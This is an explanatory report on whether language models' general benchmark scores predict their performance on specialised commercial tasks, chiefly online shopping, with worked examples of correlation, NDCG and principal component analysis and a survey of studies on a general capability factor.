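# Does general language-model capability carry over to specialised commercial tasks without domain training?

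## What is being asked, and the tests involved

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and follow instructions on almost any subject. Developers compare these models on general benchmarks, which test broad knowledge, reasoning or common sense rather than skill in a particular trade. A general leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a set of these benchmarks. Companies use the same models for narrow jobs, such as sorting an online shop's catalogue or checking a contract. They have to decide whether a model's rank helps predict how well it will do these jobs, and whether to train it further on their own data. Online retail offers the most direct evidence on both questions.

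*Shopping MMLU* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 57 tasks and 20,799 questions built from Amazon data. The paper shows a few questions that Anthropic's model Claude got wrong, though the figure does not give the version. One asks which phrase in the customer search query "x470 itx mini" names the product line. Claude answered "mini", but the correct answer is "x470", a model of computer motherboard; "itx mini" is its size. Another asks whether Apple's AirPods or a pair of wired House of Marley headphones would work with Apple's adapter from the Lightning port to a 3.5 mm headphone jack. Claude chose the AirPods, which are wireless and cannot plug into an adapter.

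The motherboard question depends on knowing the term "x470", and a three-word query gives no context for guessing what it means. According to the *Alibaba International E-commerce Product Search Competition DcuRAGONs Team Technical Report* (2025), general models often lack the terms and abbreviations found in shopping search logs. The headphone question, by contrast, describes the AirPods as wireless earbuds, and a model can go wrong by applying the rule of thumb that Apple products go together. A better general reasoner might get this question right without any shopping data, but reasoning alone will not reveal what "x470" means. Both examples are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often a model fails.

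### Three questions in one

Asking whether capability "transfers" to a trade may mean asking about any of three things. Rank transfer means that models that do better on general benchmarks also do better on the domain task. A domain task is a task from the trade, such as judging whether a product matches a search query. Sufficiency means that a general model performs at the level the job requires. The added value of domain training is how much a model improves on the domain task after training on the trade's data, other things equal.

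The answers can differ. Suppose a shop tries three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, on two jobs, before and after training them on its own data. The numbers are invented.

| Model | General leaderboard | Matching products to queries (shop needs 90) | Matching, after domain training | Writing product titles (shop needs 80) | Titles, after domain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50 | 62 | 84 | 88 | 88 |
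| Birch | 60 | 70 | 88 | 86 | 87 |
| Cedar | 70 | 78 | 92 | 87 | 87 |

On matching, the three models rank in the same order as on the leaderboard, but none is good enough without domain training. Training on the shop's data adds between 14 and 22 points, which makes only Cedar good enough. On titles, the leaderboard doesn't predict the order, and the weakest general model scores highest. This matters little because all three are good enough from the start and domain training adds at most a point.

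"Other things equal" means that the models compared should differ only in domain training. Ash after training beats Cedar before training on the matching job, 84 to 78, and a shop choosing between those two would be right to take Ash. But that 6-point gap mixes the effect of the training with the difference between the two models. Domain training itself added 22 points to Ash's score. *EURO-5K* (2026), a study of software that finds reporting obligations in EU law, has a real example of this. A general model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat both a 7-billion-parameter legal model and that model's general counterpart by 2 to 3 points, but it differed from them in size, design and original training. The fair comparison was between the two 7-billion-parameter models, where legal training added 0.3 points, which is within the noise.

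Keeping the questions apart shows that two studies of online shopping contradict each other less than they appear to. Jin and colleagues conclude from correlations between scores that general knowledge "transfers well" to online shopping, which is evidence of rank transfer. *OxyEcomBench* (2026), a later shopping benchmark that uses images as well as text, concludes that general competence "does not transfer cleanly". This is partly because 20 very different models all scored in a narrow band with a low ceiling, which bears on sufficiency. The models' order also did not match the familiar general one, and on that point the two studies disagree.

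### How a model is made, and how a trade adapts it

A developer begins with pretraining. The model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T, the quantity to make small is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. The outcome is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do as it is told. General instruction fine-tuning comes next: the developer trains the base model on example instructions of all kinds together with good answers. Most developers then add preference training, which steers the model towards the answers that human or automatic judges like better. According to *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026), these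 later stages bring out broad behaviours such as reasoning and following instructions. Any later training for a trade inherits those behaviours and can also damage them. That is a real cost, because a financial assistant still has to cope with an unfamiliar instruction, and a medical one still needs ordinary reading comprehension.

A trade can then adapt the finished model in several ways. Here, domain training means any adaptation that changes the model's parameters in response to data from the trade.

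Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user, or the company behind the service, describes the task in words and may add a few worked examples. Prompting without examples is called "zero-shot". Jin and colleagues tested their models zero-shot because real customers don't prepare examples when they ask a question. Each prompt did tell the model that it was a helpful online shopping assistant, so even the "untrained" models had that much adaptation.

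Search and tools also leave the model's parameters unchanged. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation as combining the model with an external search. In a shop, for example, software could look up the query in the catalogue and then give the model the results along with the question. This would probably have settled "x470" without any training. With tools, the model writes a request to another program, such as a stock database, and reads the reply. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that do this from a prompt alone and models that learned it through worked examples or rewards. Such training counts as domain training only if it uses the trade's own tools or data.

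Instruction fine-tuning on domain data works like general instruction fine-tuning but uses examples from the trade. Jin and colleagues included three such models, the eCeLLM family, made by fine-tuning three general models on shopping instructions. Eight of the ten kinds of task in the training data concerned customer behaviour, so the data covered only part of what a shop does. According to *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025), the hardest part of fine-tuning is often assembling enough representative examples, particularly where privacy rules out sending data to outsiders. A model that has learned to call one set of tools may also need retraining when the tools change. *ADEPT* (2025) lists reinforcement learning as another route, in which the model tries the task and training changes its parameters to strengthen whatever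 earned a reward.

Continued pretraining resumes next-word prediction on a large amount of text from one domain. *JD Oxygen AI Item Center (Oxygen AIIC) V1* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese retailer JD.com, cites e-Llama as an example in online shopping. *Multi-objective Aligned Bidword Generation Model for E-commerce Search Advertising* (2025) reports that open models do only moderately well on customers' queries and product data because these look so unlike ordinary language. The developers therefore continued pretraining their model on shopping text before fine-tuning it to rewrite queries.

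Training on a lot of raw text may make a model worse at following instructions, because the text looks nothing like a conversation. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, which is to train a small set of added parameters on the base model and then attach it to the instruction-tuned version. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight general models to German medicine and tested them at 18 checkpoints. Ratings of the models' free-text answers reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while scores on factual multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion to reach the same point. The models learned to sound medical before they learned more medicine, so a trial that stopped early and relied on ratings would overstate what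 the training had done.

The oldest option is a task-specific model, which is usually small and built for one job, such as ranking search results. Many start from an encoder, a network that turns text into numbers for sorting or ranking and does not write. *RexBERT* (2026) is a family of encoders for shopping, whose developers collected more than 350 billion tokens of commerce text to pretrain them. Developers train task-specific models on the trade's data, but in practice these models replace the general model instead of improving it. Their scores are most useful as a benchmark for sufficiency, since a shop could get that performance without a general model.

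Authors use training terms loosely. The DcuRAGONs team's "task-adaptive pretraining", for instance, is supervised training on labelled examples, which this report calls fine-tuning. A model without domain training may also have seen domain data. The RexBERT developers got much of their corpus by filtering a general web collection for commerce text, so a model with ordinary web pretraining has probably read a good deal about products. But as Jin and colleagues point out, it has rarely seen customers' behaviour, such as which product somebody clicked after a particular search.

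### The general tests

Jin and colleagues compared their shopping scores with scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged results from six tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, launched the leaderboard in 2023. Its *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* page describes the tests roughly as follows.

- MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law.
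- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in mathematics that take several steps to solve.
- Winogrande: commonsense puzzles in which the model has to work out which person or thing a sentence refers to.
- HellaSwag: commonsense inference about what happens next, which people get right about 95% of the time.
- TruthfulQA: questions that tempt a model to repeat falsehoods common on the internet.
- ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge: grade-school science questions.

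None of the leaderboard's tests is about shopping. The closest material is probably MMLU's marketing exam, one of its 57 subjects. The leaderboard also put worked examples before most questions, up to 25 for ARC, while the shopping test used none.

Hugging Face archived this version in June 2024. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives the reasons. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Training sets had come to include questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, so some scores partly measured memorisation, and MMLU contained wrong answers. The new version used six harder tests, including a revised MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A post by burtenshaw on Hugging Face's site declared the new version retired in March 2025.

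The general leaderboards of late 2026 are quite different. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Most of the weight falls on long tasks that a model carries out with software, such as multi-week business projects, changes to real code and research workflows. Only the general-knowledge group, which uses direct questions with short answers, has much in common with the old six. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index, to guard against models that have seen the test. In September the company had dropped the hardest portion of GPQA because models had saturated it. The part of the index closest to retail is a set of simulated office workflows, including sales, marketing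 and customer support, with a weight of 5%. The nine tests also rank models differently. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of them, and five other models took first place on the other six between them.

Epoch AI, a research institute, instead fits one scale of general capability to many tests at once. According to its *Included benchmarks* page, the scale draws on 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The benchmarks still include all six early tests except TruthfulQA. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the scale and still be very capable in its own domain.

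In 2024, "good on general benchmarks" meant good at school and university exam questions, but by late 2026 it means something closer to good at a week's desk work. A finding about rankings based on exam questions may not hold for rankings based on the newer tests.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Studies of rank transfer usually take a group of models, score each on a general test and on a domain task, and summarise the relation in one number between −1 and 1. Two such numbers are common. Take five invented models:

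| Model | General score | Rank | Shopping score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 55 | 3 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 57 | 4 |
| E | 80 | 5 | 80 | 5 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. With x for the general score, y for the shopping score, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

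The averages are 60 and 58. The products of the deviations add up to 690 and the squared deviations to 1,000 and 658, so r = 690 / √658,000 ≈ 0.85.

The Spearman correlation looks only at the order. It is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and when no two models tie it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and dᵢ the difference between a model's two ranks. Only A and B have swapped places, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

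Pearson correlation can change when Spearman does not. If model E scored 60 on the shopping test instead of 80, the order would be the same and Spearman would stay at 0.90, but the points would lie closer to a line and Pearson would rise to 0.93. Neither changes if every model loses 30 points on the shopping test, so a high correlation doesn't show whether the models are good enough for the task. Spearman suits the question of rank transfer better because it depends only on order. Jin and colleagues nonetheless used Pearson when they compared their shopping tasks with one another, so their figures depend on how far ahead the strongest models are as well as on which models those are.

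## Shopping scores compared with general leaderboards

Shopping MMLU, published in October 2024 by Jin and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, is the study most often cited as evidence that general capability carries over to online shopping. The newest models tested were from that spring. Those models have long been superseded, and the leaderboard used for comparison has closed, so the results show how one generation of models behaved.

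### What the benchmark contains

Most of the questions come from Amazon's internal records of its catalogue, product descriptions, reviews and browsing sessions. Others come from public Amazon datasets, and Claude 2 generated or selected material for four tasks, such as unit conversion. Claude 2 is also one of the models tested, so it may have had a slight advantage on those four. The paper reports 20,799 questions, though the task lists in its appendix add up to about 20,600.

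The 57 tasks fall under four skills.

| Skill | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept understanding | 27 | Choose a synonym for a product category |
| Knowledge reasoning | 8 | Work out the total volume of two 46-ounce bottles of agave nectar |
| User behaviour | 15 | Guess the next search of someone who typed "crinlin" and then clicked on two crinoline petticoats |
| Multilingual ability | 7 | Match a product to its listing in another language |

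They also come in five formats, each with its own way of scoring.

| Format | Tasks | What the model has to produce | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 34 | One number or letter | Accuracy |
| Retrieval | 8 | Three items from a list of candidates | Hit rate@3 |
| Ranking | 2 | An order for five products | NDCG |
| Named entity recognition | 1 | The words of a given kind in a search query, such as the brand | Micro-F1 |
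| Generation | 12 | Free text, such as a product title | Similarity to a reference text |

Hit rate@3 is the share of the correct items that the model included among its three. Micro-F1 combines precision (how many of the extracted words were right) with recall (how many of the right words the model extracted) as 2PR/(P + R). NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, rewards putting relevant products near the top. With rel(i) for the relevance of the product in place i,

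DCG = Σᵢ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1)

and NDCG is this sum divided by the sum for the best possible order. If only one of the five products is relevant and the model puts it last, the score is still 1/log₂6 ≈ 0.39. A model that is hopeless at ranking therefore gets far more than zero, while one that is hopeless at retrieval can get exactly zero. An average over all these formats is useful for comparing models, but a score of 70 doesn't mean that the model gets 70% of shopping questions right.

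The score for a skill is the unweighted average of its task scores. The task of predicting a review's star rating has 552 questions, while guessing a shopper's next search has 60. On a 60-question task, the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so two equally good models can easily score several points apart.

The data was also cleaned by hand. For example, browsing sessions in which the shopper abruptly changed intention were removed, and every model then did better. That is sensible for a test with one right answer per question, but real shoppers change their minds, so the scores probably slightly overstate how well the models would do in live use.

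All models received the same zero-shot prompts, at a setting that minimises randomness. Because the prompts contain no examples, the scores don't depend on which examples were chosen, but a model has to follow the format from the instruction alone. A base model that could answer a retrieval question scores zero on it if it writes conversational text instead of three numbers, so the scores partly measure how well a model follows instructions.

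### Scores of the 27 models

Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's ChatGPT (the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5) were closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service or a partner's. The other 24 were open models, whose parameters anyone can download, including Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen families. Sizes in model names are in billions of parameters. The table shows 12 of the 27 models, with the average of the four skills in the last column.

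| Model | Concepts | Reasoning | Behaviour | Multilingual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.8 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 67.8 | 72.6 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 68.6 |
| Claude 2 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 71.7 | 68.9 | 64.1 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| ChatGPT | 75.6 | 65.0 | 59.8 | 60.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 67.2 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
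| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 65.3 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.4 | 58.1 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 61.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 | 47.9 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 58.0 | 49.7 | 44.2 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 61.8 | 40.7 | 44.2 | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 45.9 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 42.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 38.2 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 27.7 | 32.8 |

Larger models scored higher within each family. The LLaMA2 base models average 32.8, 42.2 and 52.0 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 rises from 50.6 at 4 billion to 67.4 at 72 billion. This is evidence for transfer that doesn't depend on any leaderboard, because models in one family share much of their design and training, and their developers did not build the larger ones for shopping. But it doesn't show which general ability carried over. Larger models reason better and also retain more product information from training, and the scores can't separate these two effects.

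A newer model generation roughly made up for a large difference in size. LLaMA3-8B nearly matched LLaMA2-70B, a previous-generation model almost nine times its size, and the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B beat LLaMA2-70B by 6 points.

General instruction fine-tuning usually helped too. Jin and colleagues compared five LLaMA base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found gains in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and skill. The gain was 11 points for LLaMA2-7B and about 7 for both LLaMA3 models. LLaMA2-70B lost 3.6 points on average, nearly all of it in reasoning, where its score fell from 55.9 to 40.7, below the 7B and 13B chat versions. Jin and colleagues suspect that strong base models overfit to the fairly small set of example instructions and forget useful knowledge. They didn't test this, and the effect may be specific to how Meta tuned that generation, because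 it doesn't recur in LLaMA3.

Older models built for a single task beat all three closed general models on the three tasks where the paper compared them.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A shop can put a few solved examples in the prompt without training a model, so zero-shot scores may understate how well the models can do. Jin and colleagues tried zero, one and five examples with ChatGPT, Qwen1.5-72B, LLaMA2-13B, Vicuna-13B (a chat model made from LLaMA2-13B) and one of the shopping-tuned eCeLLM models. They used 16 tasks, chosen because scores on them closely tracked the score for the whole skill. For each task they set aside 20 questions, drew the examples from those at random, and averaged the scores over five draws.

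In many cases the examples made no difference. On the user-behaviour tasks, ChatGPT, Vicuna-13B and the eCeLLM model did worse with them, and on the reasoning tasks no model improved. Examples that included reasoning, written by GPT-4 and checked by the researchers, raised scores on product arithmetic considerably. On compatibility questions, like the one about the AirPods, results were mixed with one such example, but with five, all the models tested improved somewhat. This makes sense if plain examples mostly teach the format of an answer. The method in a solved sum also works on the next sum, but one solved compatibility question is little help in judging whether two other products fit together.

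### How the shopping tasks move together

Models' scores correlate positively in 1,589 of the 1,596 possible pairs of the 57 tasks. The mean Pearson correlation is 0.557, with a standard deviation of 0.209. This is a moderate correlation, at which a straight-line prediction from scores on one task accounts for about 31% of the variation in scores on another. A model's score on sorting products into categories therefore gives some indication of how well it will rank search results, but not a precise one.

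Between the four skills the correlations are all at least 0.9, which sounds like a much stronger finding. Most of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose that every pair of tasks correlates at ρ and that all tasks spread the models equally widely. Then the average of m tasks and the average of n other tasks correlate at

r = ρ√(mn) / √{[1 + (m − 1)ρ] [1 + (n − 1)ρ]}

With a correlation of ρ = 0.557 between individual tasks, average scores on the 7 multilingual tasks and the 8 reasoning tasks should correlate at 0.90, and those on the 27 concept tasks and the 15 behaviour tasks at 0.96. These correlations are higher because variation specific to single tasks largely cancels out in the averages. Correlations of about 0.9 between skills would therefore be expected even if the division into skills meant nothing. For a shop that needs a model for one particular task, 0.557 is the more relevant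 figure.

Even when average scores correlate highly, the order of two models can also change from one skill to another. ChatGPT beat Qwen1.5-72B by 4 points on concepts but lost to it by about 4 points on each of the other skills.

Seven pairs correlate negatively, most of them only just.

| Task in which the model writes text | Other task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Name an attribute from its description | Predict a review's star rating | −0.245 |
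| Explain a product category | Predict a review's star rating | −0.111 |
| Name an attribute from its description | Identify the topic of a conversation | −0.077 |
| Name an attribute from its description | Rank products for a Spanish or Japanese query | −0.047 |
| Write a review | Rank products for a Spanish or Japanese query | −0.028 |
| Name a product category from its description | Predict a review's star rating | −0.019 |
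| Name an attribute from its description | Rank products for a query | −0.0005 |

All seven negative pairs include a task in which the model writes text and a program scores it by similarity to a reference answer. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers, x and y, and calculates their cosine similarity, x·y / (|x||y|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Ten of the 57 tasks are scored this way, and 515 of the 1,596 pairs, about a third, include at least one of them. It is unlikely that all seven negative pairs fall in that third by chance, even though some pairs share a task.

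Jin and colleagues found that the metric misjudged individual answers. For one description, the reference answer was "Inside Diameter". Three models answered "inner diameter" and got 0.861. ChatGPT answered "inside diameter: 3 inches", inventing the measurement, and got 0.889 because it shared two words with the reference. Where the reference was "Number of Pieces", the sensible "quantity per unit" got 0.406 and the muddled "quantity or pieces" got 0.745. On tasks like these a better model can score lower, which reduces the correlations. The true correlation between writing tasks and the rest is therefore probably higher than measured, and the mean of 0.557 may be a little low.

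The metric can't be the full explanation, since it accounts for only one side of each pair. The other side is nearly always a judgement about customers. In three pairs it is the star rating a reviewer gave, and in three more it is the relevance of products to a search. General ability may matter less for those tasks, but 27 models and correlations this close to zero aren't enough to settle the question.

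### The comparison with the Open LLM Leaderboard

The paper bases its claim that general knowledge transfers well on correlations between scores on each of the four shopping skills and scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. All four correlations were strongly positive, and the paper recommends starting from a strong base model when building a shopping assistant.

The published evidence is a strip of four coloured squares. Readers can only estimate the values from a colour scale marked at 0.8 and 0.9, because the text gives no figures. The paper also doesn't say how many models the squares cover. The general leaderboard ranked open models, so the three closed ones, including the best model in the study, may be missing. The paper doesn't break the leaderboard down into its six tests, so readers can't tell whether commonsense puzzles or school mathematics predicted shopping scores better. The companion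 page, Hugging Face's *Shopping MMLU Leaderboard*, lists the four shopping skills but no general scores.

MMLU, one of the six tests, can be used for a rough check. Developers often measure it in their own ways, which makes their figures hard to compare, so Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, ran it on many models with the same simple prompts. Twelve of those models also appear in the shopping study, and their MMLU scores correlate at about 0.91 with their average shopping scores. This agrees with the coloured squares and uses general scores measured outside the shopping study.

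Among these models in 2024, the ones that did better on school and university exam questions also did better on Amazon's shopping questions. Claiming that knowledge transfers goes further than a correlation can support. Average scores in the sample range from 32.8 to 72.6, and such a wide spread makes a high correlation easy to get. Shops usually choose among a few strong models, where the ranking is less dependable than it is between models as far apart as LLaMA2-7B and Claude 3 Sonnet.

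### Later results

The 2024 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest hosted by Amazon, used the same benchmark. *Winning Amazon KDD Cup’24* (Deotte, Sorokin and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning entry, a model that the chip company NVIDIA fine-tuned on shopping data. Before fine-tuning, the team tested several general models. On the overall track of 11,720 questions, Qwen2-72B scored 74.9, LLaMA3-70B 71.8, Smaug-72B 69.8 and Bagel-34B 68.3. The team says these results match public benchmarks but doesn't give the public benchmark scores.

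On the reasoning track, Bagel-34B scored 66.1, LLaMA3-70B 65.3 and Qwen2-72B 64.1, the reverse of their overall order. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance on 1,896 questions. Still, a shop that picked the overall winner for product reasoning would have gained nothing by it.

The contest was still encouraging for a strong general model. According to the team's slides, by Schifferrer, Titericz and colleagues (2024), in *Amazon KDD Cup 2024*, Qwen2-72B without domain training would have finished fourth on the overall track, in a competition with more than 500 teams. The team had already worked on its prompts.

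*Compass-v3* (2025) covers newer models. It is a report by Shopee, a large online retailer in Southeast Asia, on its shopping model of the same name. For comparison, Shopee ran seven general models on Shopping MMLU, 13 general tests in English and its own shopping test in seven languages. The general tests include four of the six from the old leaderboard.

| Model | General tests | Shopping MMLU | Shopee's own test |
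|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1 | 86.7 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.9 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.6 | 84.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 85.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.7 | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 | 79.8 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 76.6 |

Shopee doesn't calculate correlations, but its figures give a Pearson correlation of 0.57 and a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between the general tests and Shopping MMLU. The model that scores highest on the general tests also scores highest on shopping. The other models' rankings match less closely. DeepSeek-V3.1 ranks last on the general tests but in the middle on shopping, while GPT-4.1-mini ranks in the middle on the general tests and last on shopping.

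With seven models, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so it does not establish a decline from 0.9 in 2024. The general scores also lie within 5 points of each other, so small errors can reorder them. Shopee's report labels its scores inconsistently. Its text assigns the table's Shopping MMLU column to another shopping test, ECInstruct, and gives GPT-4.1 a score of 45.6 on Shopping MMLU. That would put GPT-4.1 level with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 chat model of 2023, so the table's labels are more believable. If the text is right, the Pearson correlation is 0.71.

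The correlation with general scores is higher on Shopee's own test, at 0.81. However, Shopee used GPT-4.1 to grade the open-ended questions, and GPT-4.1 came first among the general models. A model may well give higher grades to answers phrased like its own, and removing that advantage could lower the correlation.

Two Chinese benchmarks from 2025 are also relevant, although neither reports a correlation with general scores. *ECKGBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions, such as which appliance needs rapid heating, generated from a database of product facts at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Larger models scored higher, as they had on Shopping MMLU, but most accuracies were below 60%.

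*ChineseEcomQA* (2025) tested 27 models on shopping concepts in Chinese. The strongest general models at the time, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored highest, which fits the earlier pattern. Models from Chinese companies generally did better than the others, especially on advanced concepts, so a model's origin mattered as well as its general strength. Judging relevance remained hard for the models. The result that fits least well with simple transfer came from a group of Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They did worse on the shopping questions than the original Qwen models, although the extra training was meant to make them better reasoners.

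## How closely benchmark scores move together

Benchmarks usually rank models in similar orders, so the correlation between general and shopping scores is not surprising. Epoch AI compared pairs of 17 benchmarks (15 by the count in its methods) and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so the subject of a test made less difference than one might expect. Some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine, so a single such pair is weak evidence, but the median of more than a hundred pairs is less affected by chance.

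The average correlation of 0.557 among individual shopping tasks is also ordinary. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 0.56 among 27 general tasks, from arithmetic to summarising news, on 29 models.

### Principal component analysis on a small table

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, too many to take in one by one. Principal component analysis, or PCA, condenses the scores into a few weighted sums, starting with the sum that spreads the models out the most. Take four invented models:

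| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Fir | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Oak | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Yew | 80 | 80 | 70 |

The analysis first puts the benchmarks on a common scale so that one with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. Each benchmark here has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 11.2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the scores 50, 60, 70 and 80 into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Each benchmark then has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and the table has a total variance of 3.

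Next come the correlations. Knowledge correlates with maths at 0.8 and with coding at 0.8, while maths and coding correlate at 0.6. With z₁, z₂ and z₃ for a model's three rescaled scores, the task is to choose weights for the sum

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃

so that c varies as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would raise the variance without limit. The variance of c is

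1 + 2(0.8w₁w₂ + 0.8w₁w₃ + 0.6w₂w₃)

and its maximum is 2.47, at weights of 0.61 for knowledge and 0.56 each for maths and coding. Because the weights are all positive and nearly equal, the first component is close to a plain average. Elm gets −1.82, Fir −1.28, Oak 1.28 and Yew 1.82. Dividing 2.47 by the total of 3 gives 82%, the share of the variance that this component explains.

The procedure then repeats, but the new sum must be uncorrelated with the first. The weights are 0 for knowledge, 0.71 for maths and −0.71 for coding, so this second component is the difference between maths and coding. Elm and Yew are better at maths, while Fir and Oak are better at coding. The second component explains 13% of the variance, and a third explains the remaining 4%.

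"One component explains 82%" therefore means that rebuilding the rescaled table from only the first number for each model leaves squared errors equal to 18% of the table's variance. For Elm, this gives scores of 53.6 in both maths and coding, while the true scores are 60 and 50. The percentage doesn't mean that maths and coding are 82% the same skill, or that 82% of rankings are correct. Yew is ahead of Oak on the first component, but Oak would be the better choice for a shop that wanted a model for coding.

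The share also depends on how many benchmarks go in. If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component explains

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

of the variance. Five entirely unrelated benchmarks thus start at 20%, and fifty at 2%. With many benchmarks the share comes close to the average correlation. When the correlations differ, the formula applied to their average gives a minimum, so the first component of the 57 shopping tasks must explain at least 56%.

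Factor analysis is similar to PCA, but it separates the variance a benchmark shares with the others from the variance specific to it, including measurement error. In both methods, a general factor is a dominant dimension on which every benchmark counts positively. The term comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To judge how many dimensions are real, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares each one's size with what random numbers in a table of the same shape would produce.

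### The size of the general factor

In an early study of language models, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of 77 base models on all six tests of the old Open LLM Leaderboard, a programming test and a multilingual test. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

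Other researchers have since done the same with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used scores from technical reports and outside testers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used 39 benchmarks, and *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covered one profession, cybersecurity.

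| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 | 23 | 95% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | 39 | about half |

The two highest figures come from the two smallest groups of models. Krakauer's five benchmarks were also fairly similar, since all of them used text questions about knowledge, mathematics, science or programming. Epoch AI's benchmarks were the most varied, including video, computer use and games, and it had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. Its lower share probably reflects that variety. A general factor appears in every row, but its size depends on which tests and models a researcher includes.

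Haznitrama and colleagues also report how strongly each benchmark correlates with the general factor. The correlation is highest for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at 0.94. It is 0.82 for τ-Bench, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in scores that the general factor accounts for, which is 88% for GPQA and 67% for τ-Bench. The general factor therefore leaves about a third of the variance on the customer-service test unexplained.

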